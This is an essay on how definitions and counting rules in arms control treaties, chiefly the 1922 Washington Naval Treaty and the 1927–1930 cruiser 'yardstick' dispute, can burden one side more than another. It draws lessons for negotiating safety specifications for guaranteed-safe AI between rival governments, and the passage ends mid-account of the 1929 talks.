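# One-Sided Definitions and Counting Rules in Arms Control, and What They Suggest for Negotiated AI Safety Specifications

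## How a definition can cost one side more than the other

Arms control agreements limit weapons by number, size or type, so the parties must define which weapons fall under each limit and how much each one counts for. They do this with an agreed procedure called a counting rule. A counting rule can apply to every party in the same words and still burden one much more than another. A definition that does this is one-sided, whatever its author intended. States have argued over such definitions for warships, bombers and missiles, and similar arguments could arise if rival governments tried to agree on a precise statement of what an AI system must never do.

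An equal cap on two states can require cuts from only one of them, depending on what it counts. Suppose state A has 10 missiles with 10 warheads each, and state B has 50 missiles with one warhead each. Under a cap of 30 missiles per state, B has to scrap 20 missiles, while A scraps nothing and could build 20 more. At 10 warheads each, those would take A from 100 warheads to 300. Under a cap of 60 warheads per state, A has to remove 40 warheads, while B removes none and could add 10.

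There is no obviously fair rule, either. If both sides cut everything by a fifth, they lose the same share by either measure. But A then has 80 warheads to B's 40, and B can reasonably complain that the treaty has made A's two-to-one lead permanent. A can reply that it is outnumbered five to one in missiles. The effect of a rule can also change after the treaty is signed. Under the missile cap, B might refit its 30 surviving missiles with ten warheads each, if it has the money and the technology, and end up with 300 warheads too. How one-sided a rule is depends on what the parties own when it takes effect and what they can build afterward.

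### The six parts of a counting rule

The unit of account is the quantity in which the parties state a limit, such as missiles or warheads. If two ports share a fishery, a limit on the number of boats suits the port with a few large trawlers, while a limit on tonnes of fish suits the port with many small boats that catch little. The unit is one of six places where a rule can favour one side.

A definition can also burden one side more through where it draws the line between items that fall under a limit and items that don't. Winston Churchill, then Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, illustrated this with a fable in a speech of 24 October 1928, which the International Churchill Society reprints. The animals in a zoo hold a disarmament conference, where the Bear proposes banning both teeth and horns and adds that animals who quarrel could still give each other "a good hug". The Bear's definition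 of a weapon leaves out hugging, and the Turkey panics.

The Rhinoceros, who speaks earlier, wants to ban teeth as barbarous but allow horns because they are "mainly defensive weapons". He is asking for an exemption, which is a class of items that a rule leaves out although they would otherwise count. He admits that horns are weapons and argues that their purpose excuses them, whereas the Bear never concedes that a hug is a weapon. The exemption also wins the Rhinoceros the votes of the Buffalo, the Stag, the Porcupine and even the Hedgehog.

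The measurement condition is the state or test setting in which the parties measure an item. For example, a bridge may have a weight limit for lorries. If the police weigh lorries empty, a furniture van and a gravel lorry of the same build weigh the same. If the police weigh them loaded instead, the same limit in tonnes causes a problem only for the gravel firm.

An attribution rule assigns an item a fixed number, whatever it actually carries or does. Under the earlier cap of 60 warheads, only A had to make cuts. Now suppose inspectors cannot look inside a missile, so the two states agree to count every missile as five warheads. A's ten missiles count as 50, and A complies without removing any of its 100 real warheads. B's 50 missiles count as 250, so B has to go down to 12 missiles. The cap and the unit are the same as before, but now only B has to make cuts.

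The last element is the baseline, the date or stock from which the parties measure cuts or allowances. Suppose B built 20 of its 50 missiles last year. If both states halve their present stocks, B keeps 25 missiles. If each state keeps half the number it had two years ago, B keeps 15. A has had ten missiles all along and keeps five either way, so it can argue for the earlier date without giving up any more missiles itself.

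These parts interact, so a delegation that gives way on one can recover the loss on another. A could agree to use the warhead as the unit of account, look generous, and get back everything it conceded through the attribution rule. Observers can therefore tell rather little from a treaty's headline number about which side will bear the burden.

### Effect and intent

A list of both sides' weapons is enough to work out how unequal a rule is, but not why a government proposed it. If A proposes the missile cap, the cap suits A, but A may have had some other reason for choosing it.

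The best evidence of intent would be internal papers, such as a memorandum in which officials recommend a definition because it will burden the rival more than their own side. But governments tend to release such papers decades late and incompletely, and an official trying to win over a sceptical defence ministry may emphasise an advantage that had little to do with why the negotiators wanted the rule.

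Knowledge of the effect in advance is weaker evidence. A competent delegation calculates the effects of every proposal, including its own, so foreknowledge mostly rules out accident. A government's rejection of a workable neutral alternative is stronger evidence. If B offers a rule that inspectors could apply just as easily and that would burden both sides about equally, and A rejects it without a good reason, A's stated reason for its own rule becomes less credible. But the two states in the example could disagree in good faith about whether a one-fifth cut is neutral, and an outside judge would have to settle that before drawing any conclusion from a refusal.

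A rule with unequal effects may also have a good justification, usually ease of verification, stability or geography. In the example, A can reasonably argue for counting missiles because satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot count the warheads under a nose cone. B can reasonably argue for counting warheads because a missile that carries ten of them is a tempting target. An attacker might destroy all ten with one or two of its own, which gives both sides a reason to shoot first in a crisis. So each state has an honest argument for the rule that suits it. Motive is hard to establish largely because a government can believe its own argument and also benefit from the rule.

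Real negotiations have the same mixture. SALT II was a treaty on long-range nuclear forces that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979 but never ratified. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the talks, the negotiators adopted counting rules "specifically for verification purposes", and one American aim was to restrain new developments that might threaten stability. Geography became an issue when the Soviet Union proposed including American forward-based systems, meaning weapons stationed outside the United States but close enough to reach Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had far fewer such weapons near American territory, so leaving them out of the count favoured the United States.

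The same treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-16, by name, which on its face is about as one-sided as a provision can be. The United States, which had asked for the ban, said it was needed for verification because the SS-16 appeared to share components with the shorter-range SS-20, and observers would have found it very hard to tell deployments of the two apart. Because the United States was justifying its own demand, its explanation deserves some skepticism. But the reason is specific and technical, and it would hold even if the ban had put the Soviet Union at no disadvantage.

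### What guaranteed-safe AI would ask governments to agree on

Guaranteed-safe AI is a research programme that seeks a checkable proof that an AI system meets a stated safety requirement. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, built the idea from three components: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes the system must avoid or achieve, and with what probability. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme, offers an example: an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. In symbols, this is roughly

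P_M(harm with the AI, and no harm without it) ≤ ε

where ε is the risk that people are willing to tolerate and M is the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Without M, a proof can cover only the relation between the system's inputs and its outputs. "The controller opens the valve" is a statement about an output, and it takes a model of the pipes and of the people standing near them to get from there to a statement about harm. The verifier then checks the system against the specification within the model, and produces a certificate, which may be a full proof or a sound bound on the probability of failure.

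The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a chance of at most δ of being wrong at each step. A proof that the system behaves safely for n steps in that model then supports a confidence of at least (1 − δ)^n that it will do so in the real world. If δ is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that minimum is about 37 per cent. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

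The specification may be the harder problem. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of the approach, compares it with the models structural engineers use for buildings and bridges, and identifies the formal safety specification as the step that goes far beyond those models. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases where people disagree about whether anyone has been harmed. They also warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track it well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the stand-in.

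Proving things, meanwhile, has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof about what a system does to people and power grids needs much more modelling than a proof about software. But if proofs keep getting easier, more of the argument will be about what to prove.

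A safety specification negotiated between rival powers is for now hypothetical, and the British programme has itself moved away from international agreement. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, backs the programme with £59 million, according to its *Funded projects*. Dalrymple originally planned to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within agreed specifications. He hoped that success would make it rational for the main players in AI to agree to use powerful systems only in this way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explained in November 2025 that the agency had dropped a planned phase of specialised machine-learning work because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon supply many of the same abilities. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded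 AI*, his successor as director, Ammann, moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity.

If governments did attempt to negotiate an AI safety specification, checking the proofs would probably be the easy part. A proof is much easier to check than to find, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. Each government could write its own checker and run it on the other's proof certificates. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a way for parties with little mutual trust to coordinate, and compare it with nuclear treaties that depended on each side's ability to verify what the other was doing.

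A certificate holds only for a particular specification and world model. Suppose a government certifies that an AI system managing its power grid has less than one chance in a million per year of causing serious harm abroad. If its rival counts a day-long blackout as serious harm and the certificate covers only deaths, even a flawless proof would give the rival no assurance about blackouts. Or suppose the two governments share a definition of harm, but only the rival's world model allows for attackers who tamper with the grid's sensors. The same system could then pass one government's test and fail the other's. The governments could avoid the disagreement by requiring every system to pass both tests, but each would then have a reason to write a test that the other's systems fail. Ammann makes the general point that a proof is useful only to the extent that parties are willing to act on it.

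Dalrymple expected bargaining over both from early on. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the nickname davidad, proposed software that would record which stakeholders had reviewed each piece of the world model and where they "agree to disagree". Human representatives would negotiate over principles and outcomes, and an algorithm would then select a bargaining solution. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, described this as a political bargain. They asked whether the stakeholders would include countries, companies or future generations, how much weight each would get, and how anyone would evaluate their gains and losses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals sought research on which bargaining methods could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in goals and tolerance for risk. A government entering such a bargain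 would have some idea which definitions of harm its own systems could already satisfy, much as state A knows how many missiles it has.

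## Tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out his plan. Nobody would build a new capital ship (a battleship or battle cruiser) for at least ten years, and each navy would scrap ships that Hughes listed by name. The United States would give up 15 ships it was building, on which it had already spent over $330 million, and 15 older ones. Britain would stop work on four new ships and scrap 19 old ones. Japan would give up seven new ships and ten old ones, and cancel eight more that it had not begun.

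That would have left the United States with about 500,000 tons, Britain with 600,000 and Japan with 300,000. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains Britain's extra tonnage as compensation for its having suspended building earlier than the others. The treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922, set long-run limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Japan's limit was therefore 60 per cent of the American and British limits, which gives the familiar 5:5:3 ratio.

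Capital-ship tonnage was the unit of account, and Hughes did not understand Japan to be contesting it. The argument was about the baseline.

### Existing strength

Hughes had a good reason for proposing to start from "existing naval strength". If one government could claim a larger share because of its special needs, so could all the others, and the negotiations would make no progress. But he defined existing strength to include work already done on unfinished ships, and the United States had far more unfinished ships than Japan.

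The tonnages in Hughes's own lists are enough for a rough check of how much this mattered:

| What counts as existing | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, without the *Mutsu* | 728,000 | 460,000 | 63% |
| Finished ships, with the *Mutsu* | 728,000 | 494,000 | 68% |
| All ships, with unfinished ones at their full planned tonnage | 1,346,000 | 749,000 | 56% |

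The *Mutsu* was a Japanese battleship that Hughes listed as unfinished and Japan regarded as complete. The exact percentages are not reliable because the totals include some very old ships of doubtful value. Still, the choice of baseline changes Japan's share by about 12 percentage points, which is more than the 10 points the two governments were arguing over.

Hughes's own method gave credit only for work done, which pushed Japan's share lower still because the American ships were generally further along. He defended it in a telegram to Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, writing that the ratio on this count "would be nearer 10–5 than 10–6" and that the United States had offered 10–6 to be generous. The offer was generous if the United States would otherwise have finished its ships, because it was then giving up a large future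 lead. If Congress was going to stop funding them anyway, the baseline gave the United States credit for a fleet that would never have existed.

Hughes also told Tokyo that his government had "not selected a ratio for Japan" and had simply measured what was there. This claim deserves some skepticism, because Japan's share was also 60 per cent in a very different plan drawn up earlier in 1921 by the General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body. Under that plan, which the historian William Braisted describes in an essay on Kansas State University's website, the three powers would have completed most of the ships they had begun, until the United States and Britain had a million tons each and Japan had 600,000. Hughes rejected those totals as much too high.

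### Seventy per cent

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the plan in principle but asked for 70 per cent of American tonnage. Japan's navy had calculated that it needed that much to win a war in the western Pacific. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the American delegation insisted on a 40 per cent margin because its own navy had reached much the same assessment. The two navies therefore roughly agreed that the ten points between 60 and 70 per cent could decide whether Japan would be able to defeat an American fleet that crossed the Pacific.

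American officials later defended the unequal ratio by arguing that it gave each country equal security in its own waters. When Japan asked for a common upper limit in the 1930s, the United States replied, in a telegram published by the State Department, that "Equal armaments do not insure equal security." That is a respectable argument, and Kato had made a version of it in 1921 when he asked for more than 60 per cent because of Japan's geographical position. Hughes refused to consider national needs, although the U.S. Navy had used them to decide what margin it wanted.

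The Americans also knew roughly how far Japan would give way, because Herbert Yardley's code-breaking bureau was reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation. According to a reader's comment, accepted by the blog's author, under the Naval Gazing article, Japan opened at 80 per cent, expected to settle for 70 and was willing to take 60 if the treaty depended on it. The figure of 80 is doubtful, because the conference minutes record Kato asking for 70 and saying that Tokyo had worked out that ratio some time before. The willingness to accept 60 is easier to believe, because the American ambassador learned something similar by asking. The U.S. State Department's *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* shows him reporting in December that Foreign Minister Uchida was prepared to yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific settlement that covered fortifications.

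This makes it hard to say how much of the result was due to the baseline. Hughes might have got 60 per cent just by waiting, even with a weaker argument about existing strength.

### The *Mutsu* and the price of keeping it

Hughes's list described the *Mutsu* as "launched", which put it among the unfinished ships to be scrapped. Within a week Japanese newspapers were objecting that the ship was already in commission and belonged with the finished American ones, according to the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*. Kato told Hughes on 2 December that the *Mutsu* had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had entered commission two days before, which would be 18 days after Hughes's speech. Naval Gazing puts the commissioning some weeks earlier, in which case the American list was out of date when Hughes read it. Schoolchildren had helped pay for the ship, and Kato said he could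 hardly justify its scrapping to the Japanese public.

The minutes of these talks survive partly because an American diplomat, Eugene Dooman, read them aloud at a 1936 State Department meeting, which Pell recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*. The best guide to the haggling that followed in mid-December is an article on the naval history site Navy General Board, which draws on the notes of the British secretary, Maurice Hankey.

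Under the original plan, each of the three navies would have kept one ship of the newest kind, called "post-Jutland" by the delegates because its design reflected the lessons of the 1916 battle. These were Britain's *Hood*, America's *Maryland* and Japan's *Nagato*, the *Mutsu*'s sister. Hughes said that if Japan kept a second such ship, the United States and Britain would have to build, and he proposed to finish two American battleships. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, objected that the *Hood* was really a pre-Jutland design with alterations, and asked for two ships of a much larger new type, the G3. Kato was willing to agree on his own authority, but Hughes refused because ships of that size would have upset his calculation of Anglo-American parity. He held Britain to 35,000 tons per ship.

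In the end, the United States completed two ships of the *West Virginia* class and scrapped two old battleships. Britain built two new ships and scrapped four old ones. According to Hansard (1922), Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons that after Japan insisted on the *Mutsu*, the government had "no alternative" if it was to keep to the agreed ratios.

Japan made a large concession to keep its one ship, losing parity with the United States in post-Jutland battleships. Each country had one before the bargain, but afterwards Japan had two and the United States had three. The total limits rose by 5 per cent for all three navies, so the 5:5:3 ratio stayed the same and did not show this change.

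Hughes's plan credited Britain with sacrificing four G3s, which made up 172,000 tons of a British total of 583,375. Navy General Board reports a clear consensus among historians that Britain had formalised the orders a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for the ships. Because Hughes measured strength by the work already done, ships that existed only on paper added nothing to Britain's share. But they made Britain's concessions look about 42 per cent larger than Hughes's figures for scrapped older ships alone, though a few of those older ships had already gone to the breakers.

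### Bases in exchange for tonnage

Kato also asked for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific. He suggested it to Balfour on 1 December and explained it to Hughes the next day. He said that news of American works on the Pacific islands alarmed the Japanese public, and that a freeze would help him defend the 60 per cent ratio at home. He wanted it to cover Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima unfortified in return.

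Hughes was reluctant at first to accept the freeze on fortifications. He said Americans would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own possessions, and he distinguished naval bases, which might be offensive, from purely defensive fortifications. He suggested that either country could fortify if it gave notice, and the other could then leave the naval agreement. But he eventually accepted the freeze as part of a complete package. Article XIX of the treaty covers Guam, the Philippines, the Aleutians, Hong Kong and a list of Japanese islands, but not Hawaii or the islands close to the American mainland.

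The freeze on fortifications gave Japan back much of what it had lost on the ratio. A fleet fighting thousands of miles from its nearest major dockyard is less effective than its tonnage suggests, and a count of capital ships would not show the difference. How much the United States gave up is less clear. At the 1936 meeting Dooman called the freeze largely a concession to Japan, but a general said the Army considered the Philippines indefensible, and an admiral pointed out that the United States had held them for 38 years without fortifying them. The admiral's evidence is weakened by the fact that a freeze was in effect for 14 of those years.

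### Weighing a ship without its fuel

A limit in tons needs a rule for weighing ships. A warship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and falls by thousands of tons as it burns fuel. Hughes's plan specified only that the same rules for determining tonnage should apply to everyone. The conference's naval experts had settled on a "standard ton" by 4 January 1922, according to the Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922).

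The treaty measured a ship's tonnage as its standard displacement, which is its weight when fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, provisions and stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Reserve feed water is spare fresh water for the boilers. A ship needs more of both fuel and feed water for a longer voyage.

Take two ships that each weigh 35,000 tons by the treaty's measure. One carries 8,000 tons of fuel for long voyages and the other carries 3,000. Fully fuelled, they weigh 43,000 and 38,000 tons. (This ignores feed water.) If the same 35,000-ton cap had included fuel, the designers would have had to take it out of everything else:

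| What the 35,000-ton cap counts | Left for hull, armour, guns and engines: long-range ship | Short-range ship |
|---|---|---|
| No fuel (the treaty) | 35,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
| Half the fuel | 31,000 tons | 33,500 tons |
| All the fuel | 27,000 tons | 32,000 tons |

If all the fuel counted, the short-range ship would have 5,000 tons more for armour and guns, an advantage of nearly a fifth. The treaty's rule removes most of that advantage but not all, because the long-range ship's tanks and the bigger hull around them still count.

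Naval Gazing credits the rule to the Americans, saying they objected to counting any fraction of the fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italy's, for example, could stay in the Mediterranean. It cites no minutes for this. When members of Parliament asked about the definition in 1929 and 1931, Admiralty ministers explained how the Royal Navy applied it but did not say who had proposed it. The Evening Post report credits the experts' committee as a whole.

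Some indirect evidence supports the American story. Norman Friedman's *British Cruisers*, in a passage that the forum thread *AHC/WI* reproduces, describes the American Admiral Mayo explaining cruiser design to a British officer, Dreyer, in January 1920. Mayo thought that nothing smaller than 10,000 tons could carry enough fuel to be of much use in the Pacific. So the Americans did have this concern, and the British had heard it almost two years before the conference. But Britain had an empire to patrol and its own reasons to like a rule that left out fuel. American authorship is plausible, but the claim rests on one modern account.

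The rule helped the United States most, particularly once Article XIX had ruled out new bases on the far side of the Pacific. Italy lost an advantage it would have had under a full-load measure, and so did Japan to the extent that it planned to fight near home. The rule was still defensible, because a cap that included fuel would have rewarded navies for building short-range ships, which was not a purpose of the treaty.

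The treaty did not apply the new measure to finished ships, which kept the ratings their own governments had given them. The premise of a question in Hansard (1929) was that the standard method would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of pre-war ships. If so, a navy could replace an old ship with a somewhat larger one of the same official tonnage, because the replacement would be measured by the new method.

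The definition also did not say how much ammunition or food a ship had to carry to be "ready for sea". In 1931 the Admiralty told Parliament that it allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, and the usual number of rounds for each gun. According to Hansard (1931), it did not know what weights other navies allowed for either. The allowance for men comes to only about 186 tons for a crew of 1,300. Ammunition is heavier, so a navy could gain more by setting a low figure for its usual load.

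### Generous readings and false figures

The United States made the most openly generous reading of the text. The treaty let each power convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and the United States chose the battle cruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A February 1922 Navy drawing of the conversion, which Shipscribe reproduces, shows how useful the new measure was, since it lists the ship's normal displacement as 38,830 tons and its treaty displacement as 33,000. Even so, the designers could not make a good carrier within the limit, and the finished ships came to about 36,000 tons.

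The United States justified the difference with a separate clause that let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. This reading had some basis, because the clause mentions aircraft carriers as well as capital ships. But the clause deals with rebuilding ships that a navy has kept, while the article on conversions sets a flat maximum of 33,000 tons. Using the clause to complete new carriers above that limit seems to go beyond its purpose. The exception was at least visible, since the Navy listed the two ships at 33,000 tons with an asterisk for most of their careers, according to Naval Gazing.

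Britain's supposed equivalent was to leave some water out of a ship's declared weight. Some warships had compartments below the waterline that the crew could flood to absorb the blast of a torpedo, and a navy that kept them dry most of the time could exclude that water. Naval Gazing mentions this dodge in a comment but does not say which navy used it. Hansard's exchanges on standard displacement do not confirm that Britain did, so the charge remains unproven.

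The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. Cruisers and all other warships except aircraft carriers had to stay within those limits. Naval Gazing says the negotiators based the limits on Britain's *Hawkins* class, large cruisers with 7.5-inch guns that Britain did not want to scrap. If so, the line between cruisers and capital ships was set to fit one side's existing ships.

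According to Friedman, the American General Board had already recommended thirty 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns in 1920, so the ceiling fitted what the US Navy wanted to build at least as well as what Britain already had. Hughes's opening plan, which came before any British counter-proposal, included the 8-inch limit but no 10,000-ton ceiling for individual cruisers. The 10,000-ton figure probably survived because it suited both countries.

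Hughes had also wanted to cap the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers at 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 tons for Japan. Britain, which thought it needed 70 cruisers to protect its empire, refused, and the negotiators dropped the cap. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. According to Naval Gazing, the size limit soon became the standard for new "treaty cruisers".

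Japan's later conduct was different in kind, because it declared false tonnages. Naval Gazing singles out the *Mogami*-class cruisers of the 1930s as probably the worst violators of the limits. The treaty had a partial check against false declarations, since each government had to report the length, beam and draught of its new capital ships and carriers. Displacement depends on those three numbers and the shape of the hull, so a declared weight that doesn't fit the dimensions will look wrong. But a government can also lie about the draught, and reporting it 10 per cent too small makes the ship seem roughly 10 per cent lighter. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide perhaps 30 per cent of excess weight this way before it became obvious.

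Other governments could read the American claim for the *Lexington*, compare it with the treaty and dispute it. Better drafting might have prevented that problem. But governments could challenge a false draught only if they could measure the ship, which required inspectors that the treaty did not provide.

### What Japan got for its 60 per cent

The treaty's defenders usually argue that it achieved its purpose by stopping a battleship race. The three main powers scrapped ships they had already paid for, and a later treaty extended the ten-year building holiday by five years.

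Naval Gazing goes further and argues that Japan benefited from the ratio. Its economy was about 18 per cent the size of America's, but it was allowed 60 per cent of America's tonnage. To maintain that ratio in an open race, Japan would have had to spend more than three times as large a share of its national income on battleships as the United States did. Some Japanese leaders recognised this at the time. Kato overruled protests from his own officers, partly to protect the national finances. Prime Minister Takahashi told the Diet that the conference allowed Japan to cut military spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes the naval officer Yamamoto Isoroku describing the agreement as "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

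This argument is weak because it assumes the United States would have raced. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history for the US Navy, describe a deep post-war recession that made cuts in military spending popular, and an electorate that in 1920 rejected President Wilson's agenda, including his plan to expand the fleet. If Congress would have followed that mood and left the new ships unfinished, then Hughes obtained a superiority that American voters were not willing to pay for, partly by counting ships that Congress might never have completed. Japan's economy could not match America's in an all-out race, but a race in the 1920s might have been half-hearted, and the 18 per cent figure is a poor guide to who would have won it.

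Somogyi and Blanton describe Japan as the power the treaty affected most, and say it bitterly opposed the limits on its tonnage and Pacific bases. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would not renew the naval limits. A fairer baseline might not have changed that decision, since by then Japanese governments wanted parity rather than a 70 per cent ratio.

Meanwhile the rivalry moved to ships that the treaty limited less tightly. Most navies had used up their battleship tonnage but had plenty left for carriers, which Somogyi and Blanton think encouraged them to build carriers. The treaty set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, and by 1927 Britain and the United States were quarrelling over how many cruisers each could have. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the naval treaties failed to end competition, though they let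 Britain hand over supremacy to the United States gracefully by calling it parity.

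## The American formula for comparing cruisers, 1927 to 1930

The Washington treaty had capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in June 1927 to agree on a total. They gave up on 4 August. The American and British navies wanted different kinds of cruiser, and any simple way of counting them favoured one kind.

Britain wanted many small cruisers with 6-inch guns to patrol its empire, and had bases where short-range ships could refuel. American admirals still wanted ships big enough to carry fuel for the Pacific, and wanted them armed with 8-inch guns. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, explains that the Board expected cruisers protecting trade to work alone, and wanted them to outgun any raider armed with 6-inch guns. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy,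 Admiral Hilary Jones*, Britain also had five times as many large merchant ships as the United States that it could convert into cruisers. Those converted ships would have been more of a threat if regular cruisers had carried only 6-inch guns.

At Geneva each delegation proposed the rule that suited the fleet it wanted. The Americans proposed limiting total cruiser tonnage to between 250,000 and 300,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, which each navy could divide among ships of any permitted size. The British wanted a separate limit on the number of 10,000-ton cruisers. According to an Admiralty answer in Hansard (1927), they would have limited all other cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, with some exceptions for existing ships. They also wanted at least 70 cruisers, which the American naval adviser, Admiral Hilary Jones, calculated would total 600,000 tons.

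A limit of 300,000 tons allows 30 cruisers of the American type or 40 of the British type, so the American rule would have left Britain 30 ships short of its minimum. Under the British rule, the United States could have matched Britain's total only by building dozens of ships that its admirals did not want.

Both governments had decent reasons for their positions. The Admiralty estimated, for example, that the smaller type would save £730,000 a ship. But British naval papers from the years after Geneva, quoted in *Peace And Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), show mixed motives. Officials recommended the 6-inch gun partly to save money and partly because their attempts to develop a good 8-inch gun had failed. The First Sea Lord, Sir Charles Madden, thought Britain should insist on 6-inch cruisers because any other position would amount to admitting that its policy at Geneva had been wrong.

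After the conference failed, Congress expanded the American programme. By February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, and 23 of them were the heavy type that Britain most wanted to limit.

### The yardstick

In April 1929 Hugh Gibson, an American ambassador and a friend of the new president, Herbert Hoover, proposed a way around the problem at a League of Nations disarmament meeting. The powers would agree on a formula, which people called "the yardstick", that converted each ship's displacement, age and guns into a single figure of equivalent tonnage. Two navies could then be equal without owning the same ships. Gibson did not present an actual formula. According to Time, he offered to explain the details in confidence to any government that asked, and neither Britain nor Japan had asked by the time the meeting adjourned.

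Jones had suggested something similar in February, and in June he gave the administration a formula:

E = D × A × G

E is the ship's fighting value, D its displacement in tons, A a factor for age and G a factor for guns. A is 1 for a new ship and falls by 0.02 a year, so a cruiser at the end of its 20-year life keeps 60 per cent of its value. G is 1 for 8-inch guns, and Braisted reports that Jones set it at 0.96 for 6-inch guns.

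The General Board disliked the whole idea. When the administration insisted, it recommended leaving guns out and using E = D × A, with a different rule for age:

A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

Here n is the ship's age in years and K comes from a table the Board supplied. Braisted reports that the Board valued a 20-year-old cruiser at half its original worth, which implies a K of 972. With that K, the Board's rule gives a ship a higher value than Jones's rule does until the ship is about 15 years old, and a lower value after that.

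Comparing a 14-year-old, 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns to a new, 7,500-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns shows how much the weights matter.

| Weights | Old 10,000-ton ship, 8-inch guns | New 7,500-ton ship, 6-inch guns |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: 2% lost per year, 6-inch guns at 0.96 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 2% per year, 6-inch guns at 0.80 | 7,200 | 6,000 |
| 3% per year, 6-inch guns at 0.96 | 5,800 | 7,200 |
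| General Board: its own age rule, no gun factor | 7,407 | 7,500 |

Jones's weights make the two ships exactly equal. A bigger discount for 6-inch guns puts the large ship well ahead, and a bigger discount for age puts the small one well ahead. (The second and third rows use invented weights.)

A higher score on this scale was a disadvantage because the treaty was going to limit each navy's total. The less each ship counted, the more ships a navy could have, so each government had a reason to understate the value of the ships it wanted. Britain would gain if 6-inch guns counted for little, while the United States would gain if they counted for nearly as much as 8-inch guns.

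The two sides' statements fit this rather well. Jones argued that 6-inch guns fired fast enough to deliver the same weight of shell as 8-inch guns, and were just as effective at normal battle ranges. Yet in November 1928 Rear Admiral Andrew Long of the General Board had told a congressional committee that a 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would have no chance against one with 8-inch guns. According to Fanning, Ramsay MacDonald, who became British prime minister in June 1929, thought one large cruiser was worth between two and a half and four and a half small ones. On Jones's weights, a new 10,000-ton cruiser was worth only about 1.4 new 7,500-ton ones. None of this proves bad faith, because although Jones had championed the 8-inch cruiser for years, he also had a technical argument for his number.

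The age factor also affected the two navies unequally. In April 1930 the British Empire had 34 cruisers that were at least ten years old and the United States had four (Hansard, 1930), so a steep discount for age would have let Britain keep more ships. A later date for the comparison would have had the same effect. In a telegram of late July 1929, the American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, suggested comparing the fleets as they would stand in 1936, because this would "better accommodate the British situation" (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*).

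Even the phrase "6-inch gun" was ambiguous. Fanning found that when American officers argued about cruisers in 1930, the General Board was judging the gun on existing ships, which fired powder loaded in bags. Admiral William Pratt, the delegation's chief naval adviser, was judging a new model that fired faster, so a single value for G could not have been right for both guns.

Stimson's telegram also proposed the new American type, a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, as the standard for measuring all other cruisers. If Britain accepted this and a few other principles, he wrote, the technical questions would come down to the "discounts" for age and gun calibre. That was true, but the discounts decided how many ships each side could have, so agreeing on a formula like this moves the dispute to its weights. The General Board had already objected that the age and gun factors were subjective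 because someone had to choose their values.

### Three cruisers

MacDonald accepted the yardstick almost at once. On 8 July 1929 he wrote to ask the Americans to send a naval officer to London with a proposal for it, and the American ambassador, Charles Dawes, cabled the letter home (Dawes (1929), in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*). The Foreign Office had already suggested that a naval mathematician from each side, "preferably without rank", meet privately to compare figures.

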